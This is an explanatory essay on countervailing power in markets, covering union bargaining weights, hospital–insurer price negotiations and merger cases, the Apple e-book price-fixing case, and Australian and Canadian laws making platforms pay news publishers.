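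Demirer and Rubens calculated that the efficient bargaining weight for employers of American construction workers was 0.42. A union should therefore have slightly more power than the firm, with a weight of up to 0.58. Above that, the union's own markup becomes the reason for low output.

Demirer and Rubens collected other researchers' estimates of union power and found that about half exceeded this limit. Unions could therefore realistically be strong enough to do harm, although those estimates come from other industries and countries. The calculation assumes that builders now set wages without bargaining, which is reasonable because only about one construction worker in ten belongs to a union. It is also approximate and relies on figures from other sources.

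The strongest evidence that unions counter employers' power comes from comparing places where that power differs. *The Dynamics of Power in Labor Markets*, by Samuel Dodini, Kjell Salvanes and Alexander Willén, uses changes in Norway's tax deduction for union dues. A larger deduction makes membership cheaper for reasons unrelated to any particular employer, so the researchers could separate the effect of unions from other differences between workplaces. They found that both unionization and its effect on earnings increased steeply with the concentration of employers in the local labour market, and that almost all of the gain in earnings occurred in highly concentrated markets.

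This evidence supports a qualified version of Galbraith's claim. Workers organize more where employers are stronger, and they gain more from organizing there. But about half of Norwegian workers belong to unions, and the state subsidized their dues, so the pattern may depend on organizing being cheap and safe.

Mergers provide another test because they can increase employers' power at a known date. In *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (2021), Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt compared wages in areas affected by 84 American hospital mergers from 2000 to 2010 with wages elsewhere. Most mergers had no detectable effect on wages. After the mergers that increased local concentration the most, pay was nearly 7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been for nurses and pharmacy workers, and about 4 per cent lower for other skilled staff. There was no measurable effect on the pay of cafeteria and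 maintenance workers, who can easily find jobs outside hospitals.

Prager and Schmitt found that the slowdown in pay was smaller where unions were strong. Areas with strong unions may differ in other ways that protect wages, but the finding agrees with the Norwegian one. It also suggests that unions are most useful to workers whose skills tie them to a few employers, even if those workers are relatively well paid.

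### Using law to build organizations

Law professors Kate Andrias and Benjamin Sachs start from the premise that poor and working-class people will often fail to organize without help. In *Constructing Countervailing Power* (2021), they propose laws to help these people organize as tenants, debtors and welfare recipients as well as workers. Their main concern is political power. In OnLabor's *Law and Organizing for Countervailing Power*, they argue that campaign finance reform, voting rights and public participation in government do not go far enough to counter the influence of concentrated wealth.

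The Forge, a magazine for organizers, treats the Wagner Act and the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 as models of countervailing power. The 1977 law obliged banks to serve the communities around them. It created no organizations, but it gave local groups something to demand from a bank. In both cases Congress made organizing easier and left the groups to bargain for results.

Andrias and Sachs divide the task of organizing into parts that closely match the obstacles unions have faced. An organization needs a steady income, and they prefer sources such as members' contributions, which the law can help collect, to charitable donations. It needs to know whom to recruit, and it needs places to meet, including online, where the other side is not watching. Its members need protection from retaliation. A law that did this for tenants might require landlords to collect dues with the rent, require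 them to let organizers into the building, and forbid them to evict tenants for organizing.

Catherine Fisk's response, *The Once and Future Countervailing Power of Labor*, places the proposal in the tradition of the New Deal, when organized workers helped build a new political economy. The history of the Wagner Act gives some reason to think such laws can work, but it also shows that their opponents can weaken them. Congress amended the Act in employers' favour twelve years after passing it, when unions were near their peak.

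A more basic objection is that an organization with power will use it to benefit its members, even if this harms others. In the Pennsylvania model, high negotiated wages benefit teachers who have jobs but hurt those whom districts no longer hire, as well as many teachers in charter schools. A tenants' union could hold down rents for people who already have flats, but if landlords respond by letting fewer flats, people still looking will have fewer to choose from. The people harmed are often harder to organize than the members because they do not yet have the job or the flat.

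Police union contracts often make officers harder to discipline, which benefits members but endangers the people they arrest. In 2003 a Florida court decision gave sheriffs' deputies the right to bargain collectively, which city police already had. In *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (2022), Dhammika Dharmapala, Richard McAdams and John Rappaport compared the two groups before and after the decision and found that violent misconduct by deputies rose by about 40 per cent relative to that of city police.

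Supporters can answer that wealthy groups already organize at other people's expense, and that refusing to help the poor until they promise to be impartial would preserve the present balance. This is a good argument for helping groups that have little power now, but it gives less guidance about when the help should stop, or about groups such as the police who already have power over the public. The mill example suggests one criterion for when to stop. A stronger union creates jobs for people outside it until the wage reaches $25 an hour, after which its members gain at the expense of people who would have been hired. Legislators would need to know the local equivalent of that wage. Even for Pennsylvania's teachers, whose pay and employers are public record, estimates went from showing that pay was almost ideal to showing that it was 8 per cent too high within about a year.

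## Hospitals and health insurers

American health care offers more direct evidence than the grocery trade, where researchers rarely see what a chain pays its suppliers. Most working-age Americans have private insurance through an employer. Their insurer negotiates prices with the hospitals in its network, where it pays most of the cost of its members' care. Insurers' claims records show what they paid for each admission, and federal rules that took effect in 2022 also require most insurers to publish their negotiated prices.

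Hospital and health insurance markets usually have only a few large firms each. Economists measure this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four equal firms give an HHI of 2,500, and a single firm gives 10,000. American antitrust authorities call a market with an HHI above 1,800 highly concentrated. Li, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *How do hospitals exert market power?* that in 2022 the median metropolitan area had an HHI of 5,078 for hospitals and 3,226 for insurers. They counted each health system as one firm because a system negotiates for all its hospitals together.

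Areas with concentrated hospitals are only slightly more likely than others to have concentrated insurers. Researchers can therefore compare strong hospitals that face strong insurers with strong hospitals that face weaker ones.

### How outside options set the price

If an insurer and a hospital fail to agree, the insurer's members lose access to the hospital and some of them may move to another insurer. The hospital loses patients. Barrette, Gowrisankaran and Town (2020), in *Countervailing Market Power and Hospital Competition*, use Nash bargaining to turn these outside options into a price per patient:

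price = (1 − θ) × hospital's cost + θ × insurer's loss without the hospital

Here θ is the hospital's bargaining weight. The insurer's loss is the profit it would give up per patient it would have sent to the hospital, before subtracting what it would pay the hospital.

Suppose that treating a patient costs the hospital $8,000 and that the insurer would lose $16,000 per patient without the hospital. With equal bargaining weights, they agree on the midpoint, $12,000. If the hospital merges with its main rival and negotiates for both, the insurer's members would have no good alternative nearby, so the insurer's loss might rise to $20,000 and the price to $14,000. If the insurer's own rivals disappear instead, fewer members can leave it, so its loss might fall to $12,000 and the price to $10,000.

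This formula assumes that the hospital loses all of the insurer's patients when negotiations fail. In *Insurer Competition in Health Care Markets*, Ho and Lee (2013) allow some patients to switch insurers and return to the same hospital. Fewer patients can do this when there are fewer insurers, so concentration among insurers also worsens the hospital's outside option.

Concentration among insurers can raise hospital prices too. An insurer with fewer rivals can charge higher premiums, so it loses more money when a member leaves, and a hospital can demand part of the extra revenue. Theory therefore does not settle whether powerful insurers pay hospitals less.

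Insurers also find it hard to carry out a threat to drop a hospital. According to *Small is Not Beautiful*, a critique of antitrust policy in health care, some insurers have tried excluding the most expensive providers, but employers and employees often insist on a broad choice of providers. Using data from California, Ho and Lee estimated that hospitals captured nearly three quarters of the gains from their agreements with insurers.

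### Hospital mergers where insurers are strong

Barrette and colleagues tested whether strong insurers limit what hospitals gain from their market power. They used 2011 to 2014 claims from the national insurers Aetna, Humana and UnitedHealthcare. Their sample included more than 2.25 million admissions. The average price, adjusted for how ill the patients were, was about $12,500 per admission.

They measured a hospital's leverage by how much patients would lose if its health system left the network. They grouped patients who were alike in characteristics such as home address, diagnosis and age, and used each group's choices to estimate how likely its members were to pick each hospital. If a system attracts a share s of similar patients, its leverage is

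−ln(1 − s) ÷ s

where ln is the natural logarithm. A hospital that attracts very few patients has a leverage of about 1. One of five equally attractive hospitals has 1.12, and if two of the five merge, the new system has 1.28. That increase of about 14 per cent is close to the average of 14.4 per cent in 23 mergers that Christopher Garmon had examined in 2017. Barrette and colleagues used Garmon's average as their typical merger.

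They then estimated how much more insurers paid hospitals with greater leverage for each of 111 combinations of area and type of insurance plan. Hospitals with more leverage received higher prices in 83 of these, although the relationship was statistically significant in only 37. They then compared these estimates with the concentration of insurers in each area.

Hospital leverage raised prices less where insurers were more concentrated. A typical merger would raise the average hospital price by 4.3 per cent (about $520 an admission) at the 25th percentile of insurer concentration, 2.8 per cent at the median and 0.97 per cent (about $120 an admission) at the 75th percentile.

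The predicted prices show which hospitals concentrated insurers affect most:

| Hospital's leverage | Insurer concentration at 25th percentile | At the median | At 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $11,293 | $11,617 | $12,019 |
| 1.2 | $11,893 | $12,010 | $12,155 |
| 1.6 | $13,000 | $12,735 | $12,405 |
| 2.0 | $14,202 | $13,521 | $12,677 |

Where insurers are concentrated, strong hospitals receive less and weak ones receive slightly more, though the estimated increase for weak hospitals is too imprecise to rely on. The two effects cancel out at a leverage of 1.33, above the median of 1.22. These results show that a hospital's leverage gains it less against concentrated insurers, but not that such insurers obtain lower prices from hospitals in general.

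The comparison also provides little evidence about markets with many small insurers, because in effect it is between areas with about three insurers and areas with about two. Even at the 25th percentile, the insurers' HHI was 3,654, higher than three equal firms would produce. At the 75th percentile it was 5,386, slightly above the figure for two equal firms.

Barrette and colleagues compared areas because too few insurers merged during the period for a before-and-after study. They therefore had to assume that areas with concentrated insurers did not differ in other ways that affected the results. Their data also left out Blue Cross plans, the largest group of insurers in the country. When they excluded areas where Blue Cross had more than a third of the market, the estimated effect of insurer concentration shrank by about 40 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

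### Other evidence on hospital prices

Seidu Dauda tried to account for the possibility that prices and concentration have a common cause. He applied a method called instrumental variables to hospital prices from 2005 to 2008. The method uses a factor that affects market concentration but has no other connection to prices, so any related change in prices must come from concentration. *Transaction prices under hospital and health insurance market concentration*, from PNHP, an advocacy group for public health insurance, reproduces his findings.

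Dauda estimated that a merger between two of five equal hospitals would raise hospital prices by about 9 per cent, and that a similar merger of insurers would lower them by about 15.3 per cent. His estimates imply that the actual changes in concentration from 2003 to 2008 raised prices by about 2.6 per cent through hospital consolidation and lowered them by about 10.8 per cent through insurer consolidation.

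If the method's assumption holds, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of places. But researchers can never fully verify that an instrument has no other connection to prices. The 10.8 per cent is an average effect of insurer concentration, so it does not show that insurers counteracted the power of strong hospitals in particular. They may also have reduced payments to hospitals that had little power.

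Richard Scheffler and Daniel Arnold (2017) compared the average price of an admission in four kinds of market. Becker's Hospital Review's *Insurer bargain power associated with 5% price decrease* and HealthPayerIntelligence report their figures:

| | Insurers not concentrated | Insurers concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals not concentrated | $16,171 | $16,676 |
| Hospitals concentrated | $17,952 | $16,994 |

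When only the hospitals were concentrated, the price was $1,781 higher than when neither side was. When insurers were concentrated as well, the price was $958 lower, which removed a little over half of that difference but still left the price above its level in the least concentrated markets. Where hospitals were not concentrated, insurer concentration made no significant difference. This pattern supports Galbraith's view that a strong buyer needs a seller with monopoly gains to take away. But the four averages come from different places, so they do not show how prices in one place would change if its insurers merged. The study also lacked Blue Cross claims.

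Li and colleagues found a different result using the newer published prices. In November 2023 they downloaded the prices that Aetna and UnitedHealthcare had agreed with 1,932 hospitals for 17 common outpatient procedures, such as colonoscopies and cataract surgery. They expressed each price as a percentage of what Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, would have paid. Prices were 11 per cent higher in the third of areas with the most concentrated hospitals than in the third with the least concentrated. They were 15 per cent lower in the third of areas with the most concentrated insurers.

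The insurers' discount was largest where hospitals were least concentrated. In areas with a hospital HHI below 2,500, the average price was 204 per cent of Medicare's where insurers were highly concentrated and 253 per cent where they were not. In areas with an HHI above 5,000, the figures were 235 and 246 per cent. An insurer can bargain by threatening to send its members to a competing hospital, but that threat is much weaker against a near-monopoly.

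Li and colleagues suggest that rising concentration explains the conflict with Scheffler and Arnold, who reported a median hospital HHI of 2,163 for 2010. Many markets that counted as highly concentrated then would now be in the middle group. Part of the increase comes from counting each health system as one firm. The difference from Barrette and colleagues may have a similar cause. Their broad areas contained well over a hundred hospitals on average, so insurers nearly always had alternatives. These explanations are plausible but untested, and Li and colleagues present their results as correlations.

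An insurer's own size may matter as well as the concentration of its market. AIS Health's *Greater Insurer Market Power Is Tied to Lower Hospital Prices* (2023) describes a study of 1,446 hospitals in which a state's leading insurer paid less when its market share was higher. *Prices and market power in mental health care* reports a different result from the Netherlands, where a reform let insurers negotiate below a regulated maximum price. Some insurers obtained much lower prices than others in 2014, but the differences were unrelated to their market shares.

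### When savings reach patients

Patients benefit from lower hospital prices mainly if their insurer lowers its premiums, or raises them less than it otherwise would. A merger of insurers, like a merger of rival grocery chains, may help them negotiate lower prices but weaken the competition that makes them pass on the savings.

Trish and Herring (2015), in *How do health insurer market concentration and bargaining power with hospitals affect health insurance premiums?*, separated the effect of insurers' bargaining power with hospitals from the effect of their market power in selling insurance. Many large American employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. The insurer negotiates hospital prices for these workers but bears none of the risk and charges no ordinary premium. An insurer with many such clients can therefore be a large buyer of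 hospital care without being a large seller of insurance. Trish and Herring measured concentration separately for insurers' dealings with hospitals and for their sales of insurance to employers.

Premiums were lower where insurers were more concentrated in their dealings with hospitals. They were higher where insurers were more concentrated in their sales to employers, and where hospitals were concentrated. The evidence comes from comparing markets, but it fits Galbraith's concession in 1953 that a strong retailer helps shoppers only while it has to compete for them.

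Most insurer mergers increase concentration both in buying hospital care and in selling insurance, so their effect on premiums depends on the balance between the two. Leemore Dafny, Mark Duggan and Subramaniam Ramanarayanan (2012) studied premiums after Aetna bought Prudential's health insurance business in 1999. The merger increased concentration much more in some cities than in others, for reasons that had little to do with local conditions. They estimated that rising concentration between 1998 and 2006 raised premiums in the average market by about 7 percentage points. Any savings on medical bills were therefore not enough to reduce premiums overall.

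Ho and Lee show when the result might differ. They modelled the insurance that the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS) offered to more than a million people in 2004. Members could choose Blue Shield, Blue Cross or Kaiser Permanente, which runs its own hospitals. Ho and Lee estimated how households chose insurers and how patients chose hospitals, then simulated removing one insurer. The table gives the predicted changes for Blue Shield from the 2016 revision of their paper.

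| Insurer removed | How insurers set premiums | Blue Shield's premium | Hospital prices it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross (16% share) | Freely | +11.0% | −1.1% |
| Blue Cross (16% share) | By bargaining with CalPERS | −3.4% | −8.9% |
| Kaiser (about 40% share) | Freely | +19.3% | +3.0% |
| Kaiser (about 40% share) | By bargaining with CalPERS | +16.6% | +0.6% |

When insurers set premiums freely, losing a competitor raises premiums far more than any savings on hospital prices could offset. Hospitals even get higher prices after Kaiser is removed, because they capture part of Blue Shield's extra revenue. Premiums fall only when the smaller insurer is removed and CalPERS also bargains over premiums. The remaining insurers can then bargain harder with hospitals, but they cannot keep all the savings because a large employer is bargaining with them.

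Members are worse off in all of these simulations, by up to $200 per person per year. They are worse off even when premiums fall, because some lose the insurer they preferred. The predictions come from a model of one unusually large employer with data from 2004, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But they show why lower hospital prices alone don't prove that patients benefit.

Regulation can also limit premiums. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires insurers that sell to large employers to spend at least 85 per cent of premiums on medical care and improving its quality. Suppose an insurer just meets this requirement, spending $85 of every $100 in premiums on care. If it negotiates $5 off its hospital bills, it must reduce the premium to about $94 or pay rebates, which leaves about $14 for administration and profit instead of $15. The insurer has less reason to bargain for lower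 prices because the rule makes it pass on the saving.

The Commonwealth Fund, summarizing Scheffler and Arnold's study, concluded that consumers were receiving little of the benefit from insurers' bargaining power, since premiums had risen significantly and insurers were making healthy profits. This evidence is only suggestive, because premiums might have risen even faster without the bargaining. Anderson, Ludwinski and colleagues (2025) noted in *Market concentration in the ACA individual marketplaces* that counties with more insurers may have lower premiums in the markets where people buy their own coverage. These markets covered more than 24 million people in 2025, most of whom have no large employer to bargain for them.

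### Telling useful buyer power from monopsony

A fall in hospital prices may mean that insurers have offset part of a hospital's market power, or that they have acted as monopsonists and pushed the price below the competitive level. Economists distinguish these cases by the change in the quantity of care, because the hospital should treat more patients in the first case and fewer in the second.

Suppose competing hospitals would perform 1,000 knee replacements a year at $20,000 each, while a dominant hospital performs 800 at $30,000. If a strong insurer negotiates the price down to $24,000 and the number rises to 920, its buyer power has been useful. If it forces the price down to $15,000, the hospital may close operating rooms and perform only 700. If the price falls but the number stays at 800, the insurer has only taken money from the hospital, as Stigler thought a strong buyer would.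 The price falls in all three cases, so researchers cannot distinguish them by studying prices alone.

In 2001 Roger Feldman and Douglas Wholey applied this test to health maintenance organizations, insurers that normally cover only the providers in their networks. Those with more buying power paid hospitals less, and their members used more hospital care. This supports the view that these insurers were reducing hospitals' market power rather than exercising monopsony power. The price studies provide weaker support. One would expect a monopsonist to pay weak hospitals less too, but neither Barrette and colleagues nor Scheffler and Arnold found that concentrated insurers paid those hospitals less.

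The test is harder to apply to health care than to most goods. Insured patients pay only a small part of a hospital's price, so a lower price may not affect how much care they seek until premiums or their own charges change. Insurers can also refuse to pay for treatments that do little good, which reduces the quantity of care without harming patients. And a hospital that is paid too little may cut staff or postpone buying equipment for years before it treats fewer people. Researchers who study only a short period could mistake this decline for a harmless transfer of money.

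The distinction mattered when the insurers Anthem and Cigna tried to merge. According to Perkins Coie (2018), Anthem's main defence was that the merged company would save more than $2 billion by negotiating lower rates with hospitals and doctors, and that employers who paid their workers' medical bills themselves would receive all of the savings. The Justice Department saw those lower rates as harm to competition in the purchase of medical care.

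The courts blocked the merger in 2017 because of its effects on the sale of insurance, without deciding whether it would create monopsony power. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, dissented and wanted the trial court to decide that question. He thought the merger would be unlawful if it let Anthem push rates below competitive levels, but not if it only gave Anthem the bargaining power to reduce rates that were above those levels.

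### The "dominant buyer" defence in court

Hospitals that want to merge sometimes argue that a powerful insurer will stop them from raising prices. In the leading case, Sanford Health, a hospital system with a hospital and about 160 doctors around Bismarck, North Dakota, agreed in 2016 to buy the 61-doctor Mid Dakota Clinic. The FTC said in its complaint (reproduced in *Unit 3*, a set of teaching materials on the case; Collins 2026) that the combined group would have more than 75 per cent of the area's market for adult primary care, over 80 per cent for children's care and over 85 per cent for obstetrics and gynaecology, and would employ all of the area's general surgeons.

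Sanford argued that Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Dakota, the state's largest commercial insurer, was a dominant buyer. Blue Cross paid according to a statewide price schedule, so Sanford claimed that a stronger provider in Bismarck could not make it pay more. A group of states opposed this argument in a brief from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2018), saying that the court should give little weight to a buyer's power in its analysis.

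A federal court blocked the purchase in December 2017, and the Eighth Circuit appeals court upheld the decision in June 2019 (Justia, *Federal Trade Commission v. Sanford Health*, 2019). The judges accepted that Blue Cross was large but relied on evidence of what it could do if negotiations failed. Bracewell's *Appellate Court Affirms Decision to Block Medical Merger* reports Blue Cross's testimony that it would have to pay more or leave the Bismarck area. A provider with a near-monopoly elsewhere in the state had already made Blue Cross change its contract terms, according to both Bracewell and JD Supra. Sanford then abandoned the purchase. Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2019) concluded that the defence was unlikely to succeed in similar cases.

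The decision follows a wider pattern in merger law. Collins explains that the merging firms must show how a powerful buyer would protect itself after the merger, and that other customers would be safe too. A large insurer might resist a price increase that smaller insurers in the same town have to accept. Courts have considered powerful buyers alongside other factors, such as how easily new competitors could enter, but have generally not accepted them as a sufficient defence on their own. The 2010 federal merger guidelines had a section on powerful buyers, which stated that a merger normally harms such a buyer if it removes a supplier that had given the buyer bargaining leverage. The 2023 guidelines that replaced them have no such section.

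Barrette and colleagues argue that antitrust authorities should take insurers' power into account when they predict the effect of a hospital merger. Their estimates support this, since the same merger appears to raise prices about four times as much where insurers are weak as where they are strong. But Barrette and colleagues still predict an increase of nearly 1 per cent where insurers are strong, so the merger needs some other benefit to justify it.

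The estimates also do not apply to a merger like Sanford's. The leverage formula gives a score of 1.28 to a system that attracts 40 per cent of patients and 2.56 to one that attracts 90 per cent, and the score rises without limit as the share approaches 100 per cent. Almost all the hospitals in the study scored below 2.1. The merger would have left Blue Cross with no other local group to send its members to for general surgery in Bismarck, however many members it had.

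## Publishers against Amazon, Google and Meta

Large insurers and hospitals can bargain with each other without first combining with their competitors. Book publishers decided they could resist Amazon only by acting together, and most newspapers were too small to bargain with Google or Facebook. American courts ruled the book publishers' joint action illegal, while Australia and Canada passed laws to help the newspapers.

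### How five publishers raised e-book prices

Amazon launched its Kindle e-reader in November 2007, and two years later it made 90 per cent of all e-book sales. It bought e-books from publishers at wholesale prices and set its own retail prices. For many new releases and bestsellers it charged $9.99, about what it paid or slightly less. *United States v. Apple, Inc* (2015), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes how the publishers ended this arrangement.

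Amazon bore any loss on these sales. But the publishers feared that cheap e-books would take sales from hardcovers, which often cost $30 or more, and that readers would come to expect $9.99. They also feared that a stronger Amazon might demand lower wholesale prices or publish authors itself. In August 2009 a Penguin strategy report concluded that no publisher could respond alone, because each lacked the resources and risked retribution. Leaders of union campaigns face the same difficulty. The heads of the six largest publishers discussed the problem at private dinners about once a quarter.

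Apple wanted to open a bookstore on its new iPad without matching Amazon's losses. It proposed an agency contract, under which the publisher sets the retail price and the shop keeps 30 per cent as commission. Apple capped the price of most new releases and bestsellers at $12.99 or $14.99. It added a most-favoured-nation clause, which required the publisher to match in Apple's store any lower price another shop charged for a new release.

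Suppose that an e-book has a wholesale price of $12.50 and that Amazon would take the same commission as Apple:

| | Reader pays | Publisher receives | Shop's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, buying wholesale | $9.99 | $12.50 | −$2.51 |
| Apple, while Amazon charges $9.99 | $9.99 | $6.99 | $3.00 |
| Either shop, once both use agency contracts | $12.99 | $9.09 | $3.90 |

The clause meant that a publisher would be worse off under Apple's contract unless Amazon changed its terms too, and Amazon would change them only if several publishers insisted. Apple told each publisher how many others had signed. Five of the six agreed in January 2010, while Random House stayed out. Macmillan then told Amazon to accept an agency contract or wait seven months for new releases. Amazon stopped selling Macmillan's print and electronic books, but gave in about a week later because it knew it could not hold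 out against five of the six publishers.

Within two weeks of the change, the average price of the five publishers' e-books rose by 18.6 per cent, while prices at Random House and other publishers stayed fairly stable. An expert for the government estimated that the five sold 14.5 per cent fewer e-books over six months than they otherwise would have. Apple's experts replied that average prices across the market fell over the next two years. But those prices had already been falling, as cheaper publishers and older books entered the market, and the five publishers' own prices stayed high.

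The publishers accepted less money per copy in exchange for control over prices, Amazon earned a commission it had not wanted, and readers paid more. Galbraith had expected a large retailer to protect shoppers from its suppliers, and Amazon had been doing this, partly by selling at a loss.

### Why the court rejected Apple's defence

The Justice Department and 33 states and territories sued in 2012. The five publishers settled. Apple lost at trial and again on appeal, by two votes to one.

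American courts judge most business agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat price-fixing among competitors as illegal *per se*, without this weighing. Apple argued that it had only made separate contracts with suppliers, and that courts normally judge such contracts by the rule of reason. The majority answered that the relevant agreement was the one among the publishers, and that it did the same harm whether a publisher or a retailer organized it. It called the idea that a strong competitor justifies price-fixing "marketplace vigilantism". In the majority's view, a new retailer does not help competition if it eliminates price competition as a condition of entering the market.

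In *Jacobs Dissent*, Judge Dennis Jacobs accepted the trial court's findings of fact but voted to reverse its decision. He regarded Apple as a newcomer facing Amazon, which had 90 per cent of sales. A newcomer that paid $12.50 for a book and matched Amazon's $9.99 would lose money on every copy, and few firms will enter a market on those terms. Jacobs therefore saw Amazon's price as a barrier to entry, and thought Apple's contracts had removed that barrier and made the retail market less concentrated. Alexander quotes his view that Apple's conduct was "unambiguously and overwhelmingly procompetitive". Amazon's share fell to about 60 per cent, by common industry estimates.

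The majority replied that the trial court had never found the $9.99 price to be a barrier to entry. Barnes & Noble had entered in November 2009, and Google was planning to enter on wholesale terms. This shows that entry was possible, though not that it would have been profitable for long.

Jacobs's argument is stronger if one looks beyond the first few years. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, warned one publisher's parent company that Amazon would eventually pay only 70 per cent of $9.99. A retailer without serious rivals might also have raised its prices to readers later. Under the *per se* rule, the court did not have to decide how likely this was. But Apple's contracts gave readers a second shop with the same prices, so readers gained little of the usual benefit of another shop.

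Later events weaken the publishers' claim that they had to act together. Once the restrictions in their settlements ended, they negotiated agency contracts with Amazon separately in 2014 and 2015. Hachette got its contract after a dispute in which Amazon spent months delaying shipments of Hachette's books. By then, however, the publishers had another large outlet in Apple's store, which they had lacked in 2009.

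### Other defendants who claimed a powerful opponent

Alexander reports that the Supreme Court has never expressly accepted countervailing power as a defence in an antitrust case. In *Appalachian Coals* (1933), the Court allowed coal producers to sell through a joint agency and mentioned the organized buyers they faced. Some lawyers read this as approval of the defence, but the Court effectively rejected that reading in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940).

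Small size does not excuse collusion either. In the 1980s about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city, which paid for this work, raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was price-fixing. Courts do allow some joint buying and selling, but generally because it saves transaction costs. For example, composers can license their music together because negotiating every use separately would be too expensive.

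Large companies have also tried the defence. Supermarkets in southern California agreed to share revenue during a strike, and argued that this would help them negotiate lower labour costs and compete better for shoppers. The appeals court decided the case in 2011 without ruling on that argument. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski warned in dissent that accepting it would let any employer with a unionized workforce claim a right to collude on wages.

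Hospitals and insurers have made related arguments for mergers, usually without success. But Congress can exempt a group from antitrust law, as it has done for unions, farm cooperatives and exporters. A bill introduced in 2019 would have let American news outlets bargain jointly with large platforms, but neither it nor its successors became law.

### Australia's news bargaining code

Google and Facebook earned most of their money from advertising, which had once paid for newspapers. Publishers wanted a share of that revenue, arguing that their reporting brought people to the platforms. The platforms replied that their links sent readers to publishers for free.

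In February 2021 the Australian parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code to strengthen the publishers' position. It let the Treasurer designate a platform that had a significant bargaining advantage over news businesses. Before doing so, the Treasurer had to consider whether the platform already contributed to Australian journalism through commercial deals. A designated platform had to negotiate with any registered news business that asked, and those businesses could bargain as a group without breaking competition law.

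If talks and mediation failed, each side would submit a final offer and an arbitration panel would normally have to choose one of them. This discourages extreme demands, whereas a panel that split the difference would reward them. Suppose the panel considers A$5 million fair, the publisher asks for A$10 million and the platform offers A$2 million. The panel will choose the platform's offer because it is closer to A$5 million. The publisher would have won by asking for A$7 million.

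Under the code, a publisher whose negotiation failed could expect roughly what an arbitration panel considered fair, instead of nothing. No panel ever met, because the Treasurer never designated a platform. Google had threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, and Facebook blocked news there for about a week. The government then softened the law, and both companies signed voluntary deals to avoid designation. Country Press Australia negotiated collectively for its small regional papers.

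The government credited the code with more than 30 deals worth over A$200 million, according to Social Media Today's *Meta Bans News Content in Canada Over New 'Online News Act'*. The terms were confidential, so outsiders could not check how much of the money paid for journalism.

Meta, formerly Facebook, declined to renew its deals in 2024. It also removed Facebook's News tab in Australia and the United States, according to Thubron's *Australia gives Google, Meta, and TikTok a choice*. The Australian government could have designated Meta, but Meta could have avoided payment by removing news altogether, as it had already done in Canada.

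### Canada, where Meta removed news

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 also required large platforms to negotiate payments to publishers, with arbitration if talks failed. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram that August, while Google secured an exemption by promising publishers C$100 million a year. Google had also threatened to drop news, and the government's draft rules had implied a payment of about C$172 million, so the threat probably saved it money. Western Standard's *Federal government in discussions with Meta over return of news content* reports that nearly two thirds of Google's money goes to print media, and that the public broadcaster's share is capped at C$7 million.

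Google and Meta responded differently to the same law, probably because Google needs news more. People use search engines to find out about events, and a search engine without news would give them a reason to try another. Meta's users come mainly for other things. Marketplace's *Meta's news blackout in Canada causes problems during election* (2025) describes McGill University research which found that Canadian news outlets lost almost half of their online engagement after the block, but that most Canadians did not notice the links had gone. Some still saw news in screenshots.

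The block was still in place in November 2026. The United States had called the Act a trade barrier, and Canada discussed it with Meta during wider trade negotiations. CityNews' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) cites a Politico report that the two sides had been close to an agreement before those negotiations collapsed in August. In return for an exemption from the Act, Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective. Canada's culture minister would not discuss the report, which relied on an unnamed official. If it is accurate, Canada was willing to accept much less from Meta than it had obtained from Google.

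A newer dispute is over whether Meta can use reporting without displaying it. Publishers feared that a change to Meta's terms of service would let it copy the websites of its business customers to train AI systems. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canadian news publishers worried about Meta's new terms of service* that the head of the Canadian Association of Broadcasters saw an "obvious contradiction" between this and Meta's claim that news had little value to it. Meta denied that the terms gave it new rights to copy news sites, and paused the change in November. If AI companies can use reporting without linking to it, publishers will have to rely more on copyright than on the threat of withholding links. Several Canadian outlets are already suing OpenAI and Anthropic over their use of news articles in training.

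### When the stronger side can leave

A simple example shows why organizing did not give the publishers enough power over Meta. Suppose a platform links to ten publishers, and each publisher earns A$5 million a year from the readers the platform sends. If one publisher withdraws, the platform loses only A$1 million, because its users read the other nine. If all ten withdraw, the platform loses A$30 million, but the publishers together lose A$50 million.

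A deal with a single publisher is therefore worth A$6 million to the two sides together. If they split this equally, as in Nash bargaining with equal weights, each should gain A$3 million. The publisher already gains A$5 million in traffic, so it pays the platform A$2 million. When the ten publishers bargain together, the total value is A$80 million and each side should gain A$40 million. The publishers still pay the platform, but they pay A$10 million in total rather than the A$20 million they would pay if each bargained alone.

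Organizing helps the publishers in this example, but it doesn't make the platform pay them. A law that sets a payment can, but only up to the A$30 million the platform would lose by removing the links. If an arbitrator orders the platform to pay A$20 million, it will pay and keep the links. If the arbitrator orders A$40 million, the platform will remove the links, and the publishers will lose A$50 million in traffic.

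The book publishers succeeded against Amazon because it could not drop their books as easily as Meta could drop news. In 2010 the six largest publishers produced over 90 per cent of American bestsellers, and few people would want a reading device that lacked most of them. Amazon tried doing without one publisher's books but soon gave up, whereas Meta has gone without Canadian news for more than three years. Countervailing power fails when the stronger side loses little by leaving, however well the weaker side organizes.

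Australia responded with a charge that a platform cannot avoid by removing news. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that parliament had passed it. Under the News Bargaining Incentive, a large social media or search company owes 2.5 per cent of its Australian digital advertising revenue, but can reduce the bill by making deals with at least eight news businesses. The law covers groups with more than A$250 million of such revenue (ChannelNews, *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News*). In the example above, a charge of A$35 million would make the platform willing to spend up to that much on deals, since removing the links would no longer save it money.

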